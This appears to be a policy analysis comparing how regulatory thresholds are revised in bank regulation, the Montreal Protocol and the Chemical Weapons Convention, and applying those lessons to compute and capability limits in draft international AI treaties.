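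The Committee guards against favouritism by varying the standard of proof. A supervisor needs a stronger justification to seek a lower requirement for a bank from its own country than to seek a higher one. For a foreign bank, the stronger justification is needed to seek a higher requirement. This would make it harder for French supervisors to favour a French bank, or for American supervisors to burden a French competitor. An AI regulator could use the same device when a government asks for lenient treatment of a national developer.

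The Basel Committee expects overrides to be rare, but neither its rules nor its public page of scores gives the number of them, so the public can't easily tell how far judgement has changed the results. In May 2026 the Committee agreed to consult on whether to write one recurring adjustment, its treatment of cross-border exposures within the European banking union, into its method, partly to make that treatment more transparent. If supervisors keep making the same correction, writing it into the formula lets banks predict it and leaves less to negotiate.

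### Dollar thresholds that follow consumer prices

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at American banks, had a simpler problem. Most of its thresholds were fixed dollar amounts, so inflation gradually pushed small banks into rules meant for larger ones. The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, a rule of 2025, introduced a formula for many of them:

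new threshold = baseline × (1 + the rise in consumer prices since 1 January 2026)

The FDIC indexes its thresholds to CPI-W, the price index that also determines increases in Social Security pensions. The first adjustment takes effect on 1 October 2027, and others follow every two years. If prices rise by more than 8% in the year after an adjustment, the FDIC makes an extra one without waiting for the second year. It doesn't lower the thresholds when prices fall, but it doesn't raise them again until prices exceed their level before the fall.

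For example, if prices rose 6% by August 2027, a $5 billion threshold would become $5.3 billion. A $1 billion threshold would become $1.06 billion, which rounds to $1.1 billion. The FDIC always calculates from the original baseline, so rounding errors don't build up.

The FDIC considered updating its thresholds from time to time instead. Each update would have started to go out of date again, and would generally have required a public proposal and comment period. With a formula, banks know the dates of future changes and can plan for them. The agency also rejected a formula that would raise a threshold only when inflation had carried it to a preset level. Banks would have known the next threshold but not when it would apply, and the agency thought the date was more useful to them.

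Some commenters argued that automatic changes would make it harder to predict whether a bank would cross a threshold. That objection is fairly weak here because the thresholds can only rise, so a bank that is below one and doesn't grow will stay below it.

The largest changes came from a decision rather than the formula. Before indexing began, the FDIC raised the threshold for its rules on internal financial controls from $1 billion to $5 billion, exempting more than 700 banks. Inflation can't explain a fivefold increase, since CPI-W rose only 111% in three decades. The FDIC chose the new level because it covered about the same share of banks and of industry assets as the rule had at first. The FDIC received more than 100 comment letters, mostly from small community banks. One asked for a $15 billion threshold for independent audits, where the FDIC had proposed $1 billion. The lobbying concentrated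 on the starting number, as one would expect with a formula. Several commenters worried that indexing would preserve old and arbitrary choices without anyone re-examining them.

Commenters also asked the FDIC to judge a bank's size over several quarters or years. It declined, partly because the statute bases small banks' exemption from the audit rules on their assets at the start of the financial year. A bank with slightly more than $1 billion could therefore still try to reduce its assets for that one day.

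### Prices or growth

The choice of index mattered more than the schedule. Over three decades, US GDP in current dollars grew 299% while CPI-W rose 111%. A $1 billion threshold would have become $2.1 billion if indexed to CPI-W and $4 billion if indexed to GDP. The FDIC chose a price index because many of its rules target banks by their absolute size rather than their size relative to the economy. It also noted that statisticians often revise GDP, and that a few very large banks could dominate an index of the industry's total assets.

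The Federal Reserve, which supervises the largest American banks, applies its own version of the Basel score, which uses fixed coefficients instead of dividing by the current sample total. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, by the Financial Services Forum, an industry group, argues that economic growth has therefore raised capital requirements even where banks have not become more important to the system. In 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed adjusting the coefficients every year for inflation and real economic growth.

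*US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that six American banks face higher requirements under the domestic method than under the Basel one, and that in December 2026 the gap was the widest on record. This doesn't prove that the American requirements are too high, because a bank that has grown in real terms may do more damage if it fails, even if the economy has grown just as fast. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that the Federal Reserve was close to finishing its rule by then, and was also considering indexing its fixed dollar thresholds, with adjustments every five years.

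### What carries over to AI

The FDIC's argument against a relative index is stronger for AI than for banking. A bank's failure may well do less harm in a larger financial system, because other banks can take over its business. But as noted for the EU's threshold, a dangerous AI model stays dangerous when better ones appear. Legislators who want to limit danger therefore have more reason to follow the FDIC and hold the threshold at a constant level of capability.

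An AI threshold couldn't follow the FDIC's indexing schedule. At the Epoch AI essay's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the index would pass the FDIC's 8% trigger in about 12 days. Even if the compute needed for a given capability took eight months to halve, the index would pass the trigger in less than a month. An efficiency formula would also lower the threshold, whereas the FDIC's indexing raises it, so a developer could come under the law by repeating last year's training run. AI developers would therefore need more notice than banks do.

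Developers can't window-dress training compute in quite the same way, because it is a running total. Once a developer has used 10^26 FLOP to train a model, it can't reduce the figure for a day. Measures taken at one moment are more vulnerable to window dressing. These include the number of registered users, which the European Commission considers when it designates a model, and test results, which developers can game in the ways described earlier. Testing a model only before release would be like judging a bank by its year-end balance sheet. Repeated tests on dates the developer doesn't know would give some of the protection that a daily average provides.

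Banks window-dressed even though accountants audit their annual accounts and their size is measured in euros, a standard unit. AI regulators have neither advantage, because developers report their own compute and the EU and California count different operations toward the total. An audit would catch a false figure but would not stop a developer from arranging its work so that the true figure fell below the threshold.

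A share-based score would also be less stable for AI companies because there are so few of them. Even in the Basel sample, which has at least 75 banks, a correction to one bank's data slightly changes every other bank's score. If one AI company accounted for 40% of the compute in a sample and halved its reported total, every other company's share would rise by a quarter.

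## Control lists revised by treaty parties: ozone and chemical weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans chemical weapons, both let member states change technical limits without a full amendment. Both use body-decided revision, in which experts report and governments then decide. Member states of both treaties have had to respond to unexpected events. In the late 1980s scientists found that ozone was disappearing faster than they had predicted, and in 2018 attackers in England used a nerve agent that was not on the Convention's lists.

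### Adjusting the ozone limits

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each listed chemical a country may produce and consume, where consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Under Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties can change the size and timing of these limits by an "adjustment". They can also adjust the ratings for how strongly each chemical depletes ozone or warms the climate. These ratings determine how much a tonne of the chemical counts toward a limit.

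An adjustment can apply only to chemicals already on the Protocol's lists. To add a new one, the parties must pass an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. They did this in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced older refrigerants but are powerful greenhouse gases.

The parties must first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If that fails, they can pass it with two-thirds of the votes, including a majority among the developing countries and a majority among the rest. Suppose 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote. If all the developing countries vote yes and all the developed countries vote no, the proposal has 73% of the votes but still fails, because it also needs at least 21 of the developed countries. Under the original rule, the countries voting yes had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the heaviest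 users. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced this test with the two majorities, according to the text that UNEP publishes.

Once the parties adopt an adjustment, it binds all of them, including any that voted against it. It needs no ratification, and a country can opt out only by leaving the Protocol. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it, and the change normally takes effect six months after official notice of the decision. Any country may set stricter limits of its own.

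The parties must base adjustments on assessments that they commission at least every four years from expert panels, which have no vote. One panel covers the science of the ozone layer, and another covers the effects of ozone loss on people and nature. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel judges whether industry has workable substitutes. The parties choose many of the questions, and they gave the technology panel 11 topics for its 2026 assessment (UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, 2025).

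### How the CFC date moved

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs from the 1986 level. The negotiators knew about the ozone hole over Antarctica but had no proof of its cause.

That proof came within months, when measurements over Antarctica linked the ozone loss to chlorine from CFCs. In March 1988 a NASA-organised panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, more than models had predicted. By late 1991 scientists had found losses at middle latitudes in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun. The parties tightened the limit after each round of findings.

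| Decision | In force | Final CFC limit for developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | January 1989 | 50% of the 1986 level from July 1998 |
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | Zero from January 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | Zero from January 1996, except for uses the parties agree are essential |

The parties therefore revised the limit twice before the original 50% cut was due. Under the 1987 text, that cut would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted otherwise.

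Industry had several years to prepare for the final date, but the Copenhagen meeting also required a 75% cut from January 1994, only 13 months after the decision. The adjustment took legal effect on 22 September 1993, according to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, so companies that waited until then had little more than three months to prepare.

CFCs were a favourable case for a treaty body. All the new evidence supported a stricter limit, officials could measure CFCs in tonnes, and some of the largest CFC makers were developing the substitutes and stood to profit from a ban. Methyl bromide was a harder case because its users were farmers who expected a ban to cost them money.

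### Exemptions for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil, flour mills and stored food. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 1 January 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approved. To qualify, a country had to show that losing methyl bromide for that use would significantly disrupt a market, and that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Existing stocks also had to be too small to meet the need.

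The parties could not agree on the first exemptions at their November 2003 meeting, so they arranged an extraordinary meeting, a step the Earth Negotiations Bulletin calls unprecedented. There, in March 2004, the European Union's negotiators clashed with 13 industrialised countries that wanted exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The United States requested the largest exemption, 39% of its 1991 level.

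The table's worldwide totals come from the UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), and its American figures come from *Critical Use Exemption Information*, by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The totals for 2005 and 2007 are approximate.

| Year of use | Requested, all countries (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) | Share approved | US request, % of 1991 level | US approval, % of 1991 level |
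|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | 16,050 | 86% | 39 | 37 |
| 2007 | 10,700 | 9,160 | 86% | 29 | 26 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 84% | 19.5 | 16.7 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 80% | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 82% | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Governments got most of what they asked for every year, but the amounts approved fell by 96% in eight years. The only request for 2025 was for 2.85 tonnes to treat a strawberry nursery in Canada. Political pressure slowed the phase-out but didn't reverse it. The panel warns that smaller requests don't prove that users have switched, because some may be using old stocks that nobody has to report.

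The totals combine the experts' cuts with the bargaining among governments, so individual requests give a better idea of how the two interacted. For cocoa beans in 2006, the United States asked for 61.5 tonnes and the expert committee on methyl bromide recommended 46.1, or 75% of the request. In its *Reply to MBTOC 2005*, the U.S. government defended its figure and demanded the research behind the lower one, including the species tested, the number of pests and the cost of converting to alternatives.

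The committee's rules encouraged this kind of reply. A country formally had to prove its case, but whenever the committee recommended a cut, it had to cite studies and identify where growers in similar conditions had managed without methyl bromide. Approving a request in full took less work. Rules like these protect applicants from arbitrary decisions, but they also shift part of the burden of proof onto the experts.

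The committee had some independence. In its 2006 round it reached consensus on 86 of 90 requests, according to the UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluations of 2006 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2006). The other four were American requests for aubergines, peppers, tomatoes and strawberries, on which four of the 31 members present disagreed with the majority about how fast growers could switch. The majority noted that growers elsewhere, sometimes in similar climates, had almost completely switched within three or four years. Seven of the committee's 38 listed members were American, though members with a strong interest in a request were supposed to withdraw from assessing it.

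The expert committee left the most awkward criterion, existing stocks, to the treaty parties. American companies held 9,974 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005, more than the 7,170 tonnes the United States reported using for critical purposes that year. The committee did not reduce any request because of stocks, and said only that the parties "may wish to consider" them.

### How the Novichok agents came to be listed

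The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad ban with three narrower lists, called schedules. Article II counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity suit that purpose. The schedules determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors may check. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons.

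Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but didn't try to list them, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020, *Updating the CWC*). A former Soviet chemist later published the agents' structures. The scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, considered the subject in 2011 but could not verify the published information, and the schedules remained unchanged.

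On 4 March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain accused Russia, which denied it. In late June Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, sprayed herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent, and she later died.

To change a schedule, governments follow a procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*:

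1. A member state sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
2. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. The recommendation becomes final if no member state objects within another 90 days.
4. If any state objects, the conference of all the parties decides at its next session.
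5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council recommends or the conference decides on a different period.

The Council therefore can't change a schedule alone, but a change it recommends is approved if no party objects. An objection can delay the change but not veto it, since the conference can decide by a two-thirds majority. A full amendment to the Convention is much harder, because a single vote against it defeats it.

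Several governments called for a change to the Annex on Chemicals in April 2018. Kelle (2022) notes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that those who wanted the OPCW's staff to prepare the change did not fully realize that a member state had to request it formally. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so on 16 October, more than seven months after the attack, proposing to add two large families of Novichok agents.

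Russia responded in late November by proposing five groups of chemicals. Two were narrower versions of the families in the joint proposal. The others were one more Novichok agent, some carbamates that the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War, and a group that some publications had described as Novichoks.

The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. In February the Council voted against the Russian package, mainly because the OPCW's staff had found that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. In April Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the conference.

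Russia then suggested merging the two proposals, but the joint sponsors refused. In September Russia dropped its fifth group, which made a deal possible. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The OPCW published the decisions as *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

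The objections delayed the joint proposal by roughly eight months, since it would otherwise have taken effect in about October 2019. Russia probably could not have defeated the proposal in a vote, because at the same conference the parties passed the OPCW's budget over Russian opposition by 106 votes to 19, according to McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. But the delay did lead to a wider list, since the carbamates and the additional Novichok agent came from Russia's proposal.

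### What the lists missed

The new entries for the two large families cover molecules whose side chains have up to ten carbon atoms, in any combination, so a chemist can't escape them by slightly changing a side chain. The parties also listed the additional Novichok agent from Russia's proposal, which contains a chemical group called guanidine, but they didn't list its relatives. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz advised the parties to list that compound's whole family and a related family, so that nobody could use an unlisted variant.

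In August 2020, less than three months after the new schedule took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was not on any of the schedules. Kelle reports that its structure combined features of several chemicals that the parties had just listed. The agent apparently contained guanidine, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control*.

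Both attacks were still illegal, because the general ban depends on how people use a chemical, not on whether it is listed. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) includes a reminder that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The gap was in verification. A government could, for instance, keep a small amount of an unlisted agent for research into protective clothing without having to declare it under the Schedule 1 rules, and inspectors had no routine reason to visit.

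The Commission can also fill gaps by designating AI models below the EU's compute threshold, but only one model at a time, whereas the ban on chemical weapons covers a new poison from the day someone makes it. Legislators could copy the chemical ban for harmful uses of AI. This would be harder for duties that apply before anyone has used a model, since a developer needs to know in advance whether it must run a safety test.

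### Lobbying and notice

Companies had little reason to lobby over the Novichok agents. The OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for them, and in August 2019 the United States asked its chemical, biotechnology and drug companies whether the proposed listings would affect legitimate business. Governments bargained with each other, as much over blame for Salisbury as over chemistry. With methyl bromide, governments argued on behalf of their growers. Revising AI thresholds would probably involve both kinds of dispute, because frontier models are valuable commercial products that governments also see as strategic assets.

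Both treaties give companies better notice than the EU's three months. In January 2020, OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explained the new duties almost five months before they took effect. Methyl bromide users faced a less predictable process because they had to apply again for each year's exemption, and the EPA says each application round takes up to three years.

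Advance notice can also help those who want to avoid a rule. Countries did not have to declare facilities for the newly listed chemicals if they had dismantled them before June 2020. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused it, Russia announced that it would demolish the centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok agents were developed. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would not have to declare the site if it completed the demolition before the deadline. A similar delay in an AI treaty could let developers finish large training runs before a lower limit took effect, unless the new limit also covered existing models.

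### Reaction time and safety margins

The table shows how much AI time horizons would grow in the time each treaty's parties took to respond, if the horizons doubled about every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026.

| Process | Time | Growth in AI time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment, with the normal notice before and after the vote | 12 months | 10-fold |
| Change to a chemical schedule, if nobody objects | up to 12 months | 10-fold |
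| From the Salisbury attack to the new schedule | 27 months | 180-fold |
| From the March 1988 ozone findings to the London adjustment's entry into force | 36 months | 1,000-fold |

The comparison is rough because a model that can complete tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous, and METR tests mostly software work. The treaty parties also had less need to hurry. Novichok agents didn't become deadlier between 2018 and 2020, and CFCs damage the ozone layer over decades, so a year's delay mattered less than it would for a technology that changes several times a year.

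Even the 12-month figures hold only if governments start at once. More than a quarter of the time between the Salisbury poisoning and the new schedule passed before anyone made a formal proposal. Unrelated disputes can also delay a body that works by consensus. In November 2025, a dispute over one committee seat delayed the Montreal Protocol's annual meeting, and the parties postponed several decisions, according to IISD.

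Defenders of treaty bodies can reply that these bodies don't have to react quickly if they set limits with enough margin. The parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened the CFC schedule twice, years before the original 50% cut was due, acting on signs of danger before the full damage occurred. Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a different kind of margin by listing large families of chemicals.

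The margin depends on how long the body takes to change a limit. Suppose governments believed that AI became unacceptably dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours. A body that needed 12 months would have to set the limit at about 100 hours, and one that needed 27 months would have to set it at about 5.5 hours, which the best public models have already passed. The same arithmetic applies to compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a guess made in the Epoch AI essay, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be dangerous today, the slower body would need a limit of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

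A margin of 180-fold would cover many harmless models, and their developers would ask for exemptions, as the users of methyl bromide did. A tenfold margin is easier to defend, but it lasts a year only if progress keeps its present pace. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the margin would last six months, and a decision made under the Montreal Protocol's normal timetable would take effect six months too late. Governments could shorten that timetable for AI. They could instead do what the Montreal negotiators did with the 50% cut and agree in advance on a stricter limit that applies automatically unless they vote to stop it.

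## Who moves the thresholds in draft AI treaties

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties that would limit AI training worldwide. Some borrow directly from arms control. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, takes principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. These drafts come from private groups rather than governments, so nobody has tested their voting rules. They differ greatly on who could change the limits.

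### Why direction matters

Whether a compute limit should rise or fall depends on what the treaty is for. A limit meant to cap what AI can do has to fall as algorithms improve, while a reporting threshold can rise with the size of training runs, so that regulators hear about only a few leading models.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a regime in which each country regulates its own developers, an international agency monitors the national rules, and only countries with certified rules can import advanced chips. At first, companies would only have to notify their government before training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but they might later need a risk assessment or official approval. This threshold "is intended to rise over time" so that it affects only a small number of systems. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP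 was possible by 2030, and a threshold that covered only runs of that size would have to be 2,000 times higher. Because the threshold is part of domestic law, each government would presumably have to raise its own.

This works only if the most dangerous models continue to need the largest training runs. Belfield states this assumption and accepts that significant algorithmic improvements would make his proposals much less compelling. Even his starting threshold would have missed most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026.

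The harm from a deadlock also depends on whether the threshold needs to rise or fall. If governments can't agree to raise a reporting threshold, some developers file unnecessary reports, but if they can't agree to lower a cap, developers can legally train more dangerous models every year.

Even a cap may eventually rise. MIRI's draft agreement, described below, would let governments lift its restrictions once researchers had a record of solving safety problems over many years. The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 would also loosen as safeguards improved. A cap therefore needs a procedure for both raising and lowering it, and the two changes carry different risks.

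### Starting numbers

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published between 2023 and early 2025. The table gives four of the thresholds in those proposals.

| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | Nobody may train the model |
| Tolga Bilge | 10^23 | Only a joint international laboratory may train it |
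| Robert Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | Developers need a licence |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10^25 | Test results decide whether development may continue |

Bilge adds a complete ban above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would also bind the joint laboratory. Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Another proposal in the review, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, uses "tolerable" and "unacceptable" levels of risk instead of compute. Those terms don't go out of date, but somebody has to decide how they apply to each new model.

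Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure* sets a much higher training limit of 10^27 FLOP, which no known run, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, has reached yet. It also limits the speed at which anyone may run a model to 10^20 operations a second, the full speed of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Chips running at that speed would reach the training limit in 116 days. The drafters' starting points therefore range from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP, a millionfold difference, and whoever could revise the number would have a lot of power over what the treaty meant.

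*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. In a separate brief for governments, ControlAI proposes national regulators that would license frontier developers and apply safety rules above certain compute thresholds and benchmarks of general intelligence. Using both would make it harder for developers to escape the rules through better algorithms, but regulators would have to keep changing the compute thresholds and adding harder tests.

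### Two councils for the same limits

MIRI's technical governance team has written some of the most detailed revision clauses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Developers could add at most 10^23 FLOP of training to existing models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training a model the size of China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be banned.

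The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same compute limits but very different voting rules.

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | The 5 permanent members of the UN Security Council and 10 elected states | The United States and China at first |
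| Vote to change a limit | Majority of those voting, if 24 hours pass without consensus | Consensus, with a veto for each member |
| Emergency change | The head of the technical body acts at once, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it | The same |
| Exemption for a run above 10^24 FLOP | Two-thirds of the council | The technical body decides, unless a council member vetoes it |
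| Meeting of all member states | At least yearly, with one vote each | Every three years, to review the agreement |
| Who pays | All member states | Council members |

Under the book's draft, ten of the 15 council members must be present for a vote. Six of those ten could change the limit, even if the United States and China both voted no. Oddly, and probably unintentionally, the draft requires two-thirds of the council to exempt a single medical project from the limit but only a simple majority to raise the limit for everybody.

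Scher and colleagues give both great powers a veto over changes to the limits. They argue that an agreement is quicker to change when few countries have to consent, and that consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But the veto also makes it harder to tighten a limit that has become too loose, and a cap is more likely to become too loose than too strict.

However, another clause gives a cautious government a way around the veto. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every run above 10^22 FLOP in writing. If the technical body proposed lowering the limit to 10^23 and the United States vetoed it, China's inspectors could still refuse every run above 10^23, including American ones. In practice, the stricter government would therefore decide which declared runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP go ahead. Runs below 10^22 need no approval, so neither government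 could block them this way, and a government that refused everything might provoke the other into leaving the treaty.

The council would rely on evidence from the technical body, which could test models from the permitted runs to learn what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. It would also watch for new ways of getting better results from old models. If it found an urgent danger, its director-general could change the limit immediately. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the rate in the Epoch AI essay, it would drop by only about 17% in the 30 days before the change lapsed. The clause is therefore fast enough for almost any surprise, but the old limit would return if either government failed to agree to the change, even by not responding.

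Neither draft sets a schedule for proposing ordinary changes to the limits. The review conference, held every three years, would be far too slow to keep the limits current on its own, since the compute needed for a given capability could fall a thousandfold between meetings. Scher and colleagues accept that the conferences may need to be more frequent.

### Restricting research instead of indexing the limit

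Neither text uses a formula to lower the limit. The drafters want governments to ban most research that makes training more efficient, so that the limit can stay where it is. Under the agreement, training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list.

The main reason is that inspectors have to find the chips. The agreement would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To keep the same safety margin, inspectors would then have to monitor any group of more than five chips after one year, any pair after two, and single chips after about two and a half. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, they would have to find single chips after 14 months.

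A formula could keep lowering the legal limit after that, but nobody could enforce it. One commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to train a superintelligence. A single H100 performs that many operations in little more than a day. The commenter concluded that a workable plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low.

The drafters want a halt that could last for decades. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold every year for 20 years, a capability that initially took 10^24 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^14, which an A100 chip can perform in one second. That trend is unlikely to last so long, but falling compute requirements explain why the drafters consider research restrictions necessary, even though they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea.

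The restrictions would not stop all progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and track many of them. A small group working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The technical body would therefore still have to adjust the limits to account for progress the restrictions did not prevent.

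Progress before the agreement took effect would be a bigger problem. MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and chose a low starting limit partly for that reason. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had needed 9 × 10^24 at the threefold rate, 10^26 at the tenfold rate, or 3.6 × 10^27 at the 60-fold rate in MIRI's own estimate. Negotiators might therefore have to replace the starting limit, which MIRI presents as only a best guess, before the council first met.

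Another commenter objected that 10^24 was far below the thresholds in existing laws, so governments might dismiss it as extreme. The commenter also suspected that politics rather than safety had determined those thresholds. MIRI largely agreed, and said it had concentrated on the safety analysis. To argue for caution, MIRI compares AI developers to someone driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. This comparison supports starting with a low threshold, but it doesn't favour 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25.

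### Leaving the number to safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which developers could train models above a compute threshold if the models passed safety audits. National AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count compute. They could also add measures. If they found a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause its development.

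The proposal doesn't give a starting number, a voting rule or a formula. The threshold would matter less than in MIRI's agreement, because crossing it leads to an audit rather than a ban. If it were somewhat too low, harmless models would go through unnecessary audits but could still continue. Setting it too high would be more serious, since dangerous models could avoid the audit.

*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, which supports the same treaty, argues that somebody will have to judge how close to losing control is too close, and that the institutes are best placed to do it. They have the expertise, and some already test unreleased models. But they are national bodies, so the treaty would need a way to settle disagreements, for example if the American institute wanted a threshold of 10^26 and the British one wanted 10^24. In early 2025 China had no official institute,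 although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. Negotiators would have to decide which of them would represent China.

### When a major power says no

Suppose a treaty starts with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and one major power opposes every change for two years. The table compares MIRI's consensus rule with a majority vote and with two possible formulas. Suppose also that changing a formula would require consensus, and that most council members would vote to follow the evidence.

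| Method | Limit after two years | If the compute needed falls tenfold a year | If the research ban works and the compute needed stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 10^24 | 100 times too high | About right |
| Majority vote | Whatever the majority chooses | About right | About right |
| Formula that lowers the limit tenfold a year | 10^22 | About right | 100 times too low |
| Formula that lowers the limit threefold a year | 1.1 × 10^23 | 11 times too high | 9 times too low |

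When revisions require consensus, a government that wants to build more capable AI can block any change to the threshold. The old threshold then stays in force and permits more capable models every year. Under a formula that lowers the threshold automatically, the same government would need the others' agreement to stop it from falling. Automatic indexing therefore gives more bargaining power to governments that want a strict limit. If the formula turned out to be too strict, they could also refuse to correct it, or demand something in return.

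Although majority voting looks best in the table, a great power that keeps losing votes can leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A cap that left out either the United States or China would achieve little, so each has a kind of veto whatever the voting rules. A formal veto at least lets a country block a change without leaving the treaty, so inspections can continue.

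Requiring consensus to change a reporting threshold is much less dangerous when the threshold is meant to rise. A blocked vote would leave Belfield's threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and regulators would receive more reports than they wanted.

### Objections and replies

Governments may refuse to join a treaty if others can later change their obligations. Scher and colleagues' agreement would protect the United States and China from this, but not other countries. The council could amend even the main text without those countries' consent, and they could only make recommendations and, if invited, join discussions. By contrast, an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol that goes to a vote needs separate majorities of developing and developed countries. A country could leave the AI agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large groups of AI chips. It could still face sanctions,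 sabotage or military strikes if it appeared to be developing superintelligence.

The drafters reply that other countries would have good reasons to join, since only members could buy advanced chips, and that the council could admit more countries. They also believe that any agreement must reflect the power of the two leading countries. These points may explain why a smaller country would accept the council's decisions, but they are a weak argument that the arrangement is fair to it.

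The technical body could also come under the control of the governments it is supposed to advise. The council can appoint and dismiss the body's head, and under the agreement the council's members provide the whole budget. Scher and colleagues rely on vetoes and separate American and Chinese inspections as safeguards. These would protect each great power from the other, but if both wanted a looser limit, perhaps because their companies had asked for one, nobody else could stop them. The book's draft protects better against this because all member states contribute to the budget and ten elected members sit on the council.

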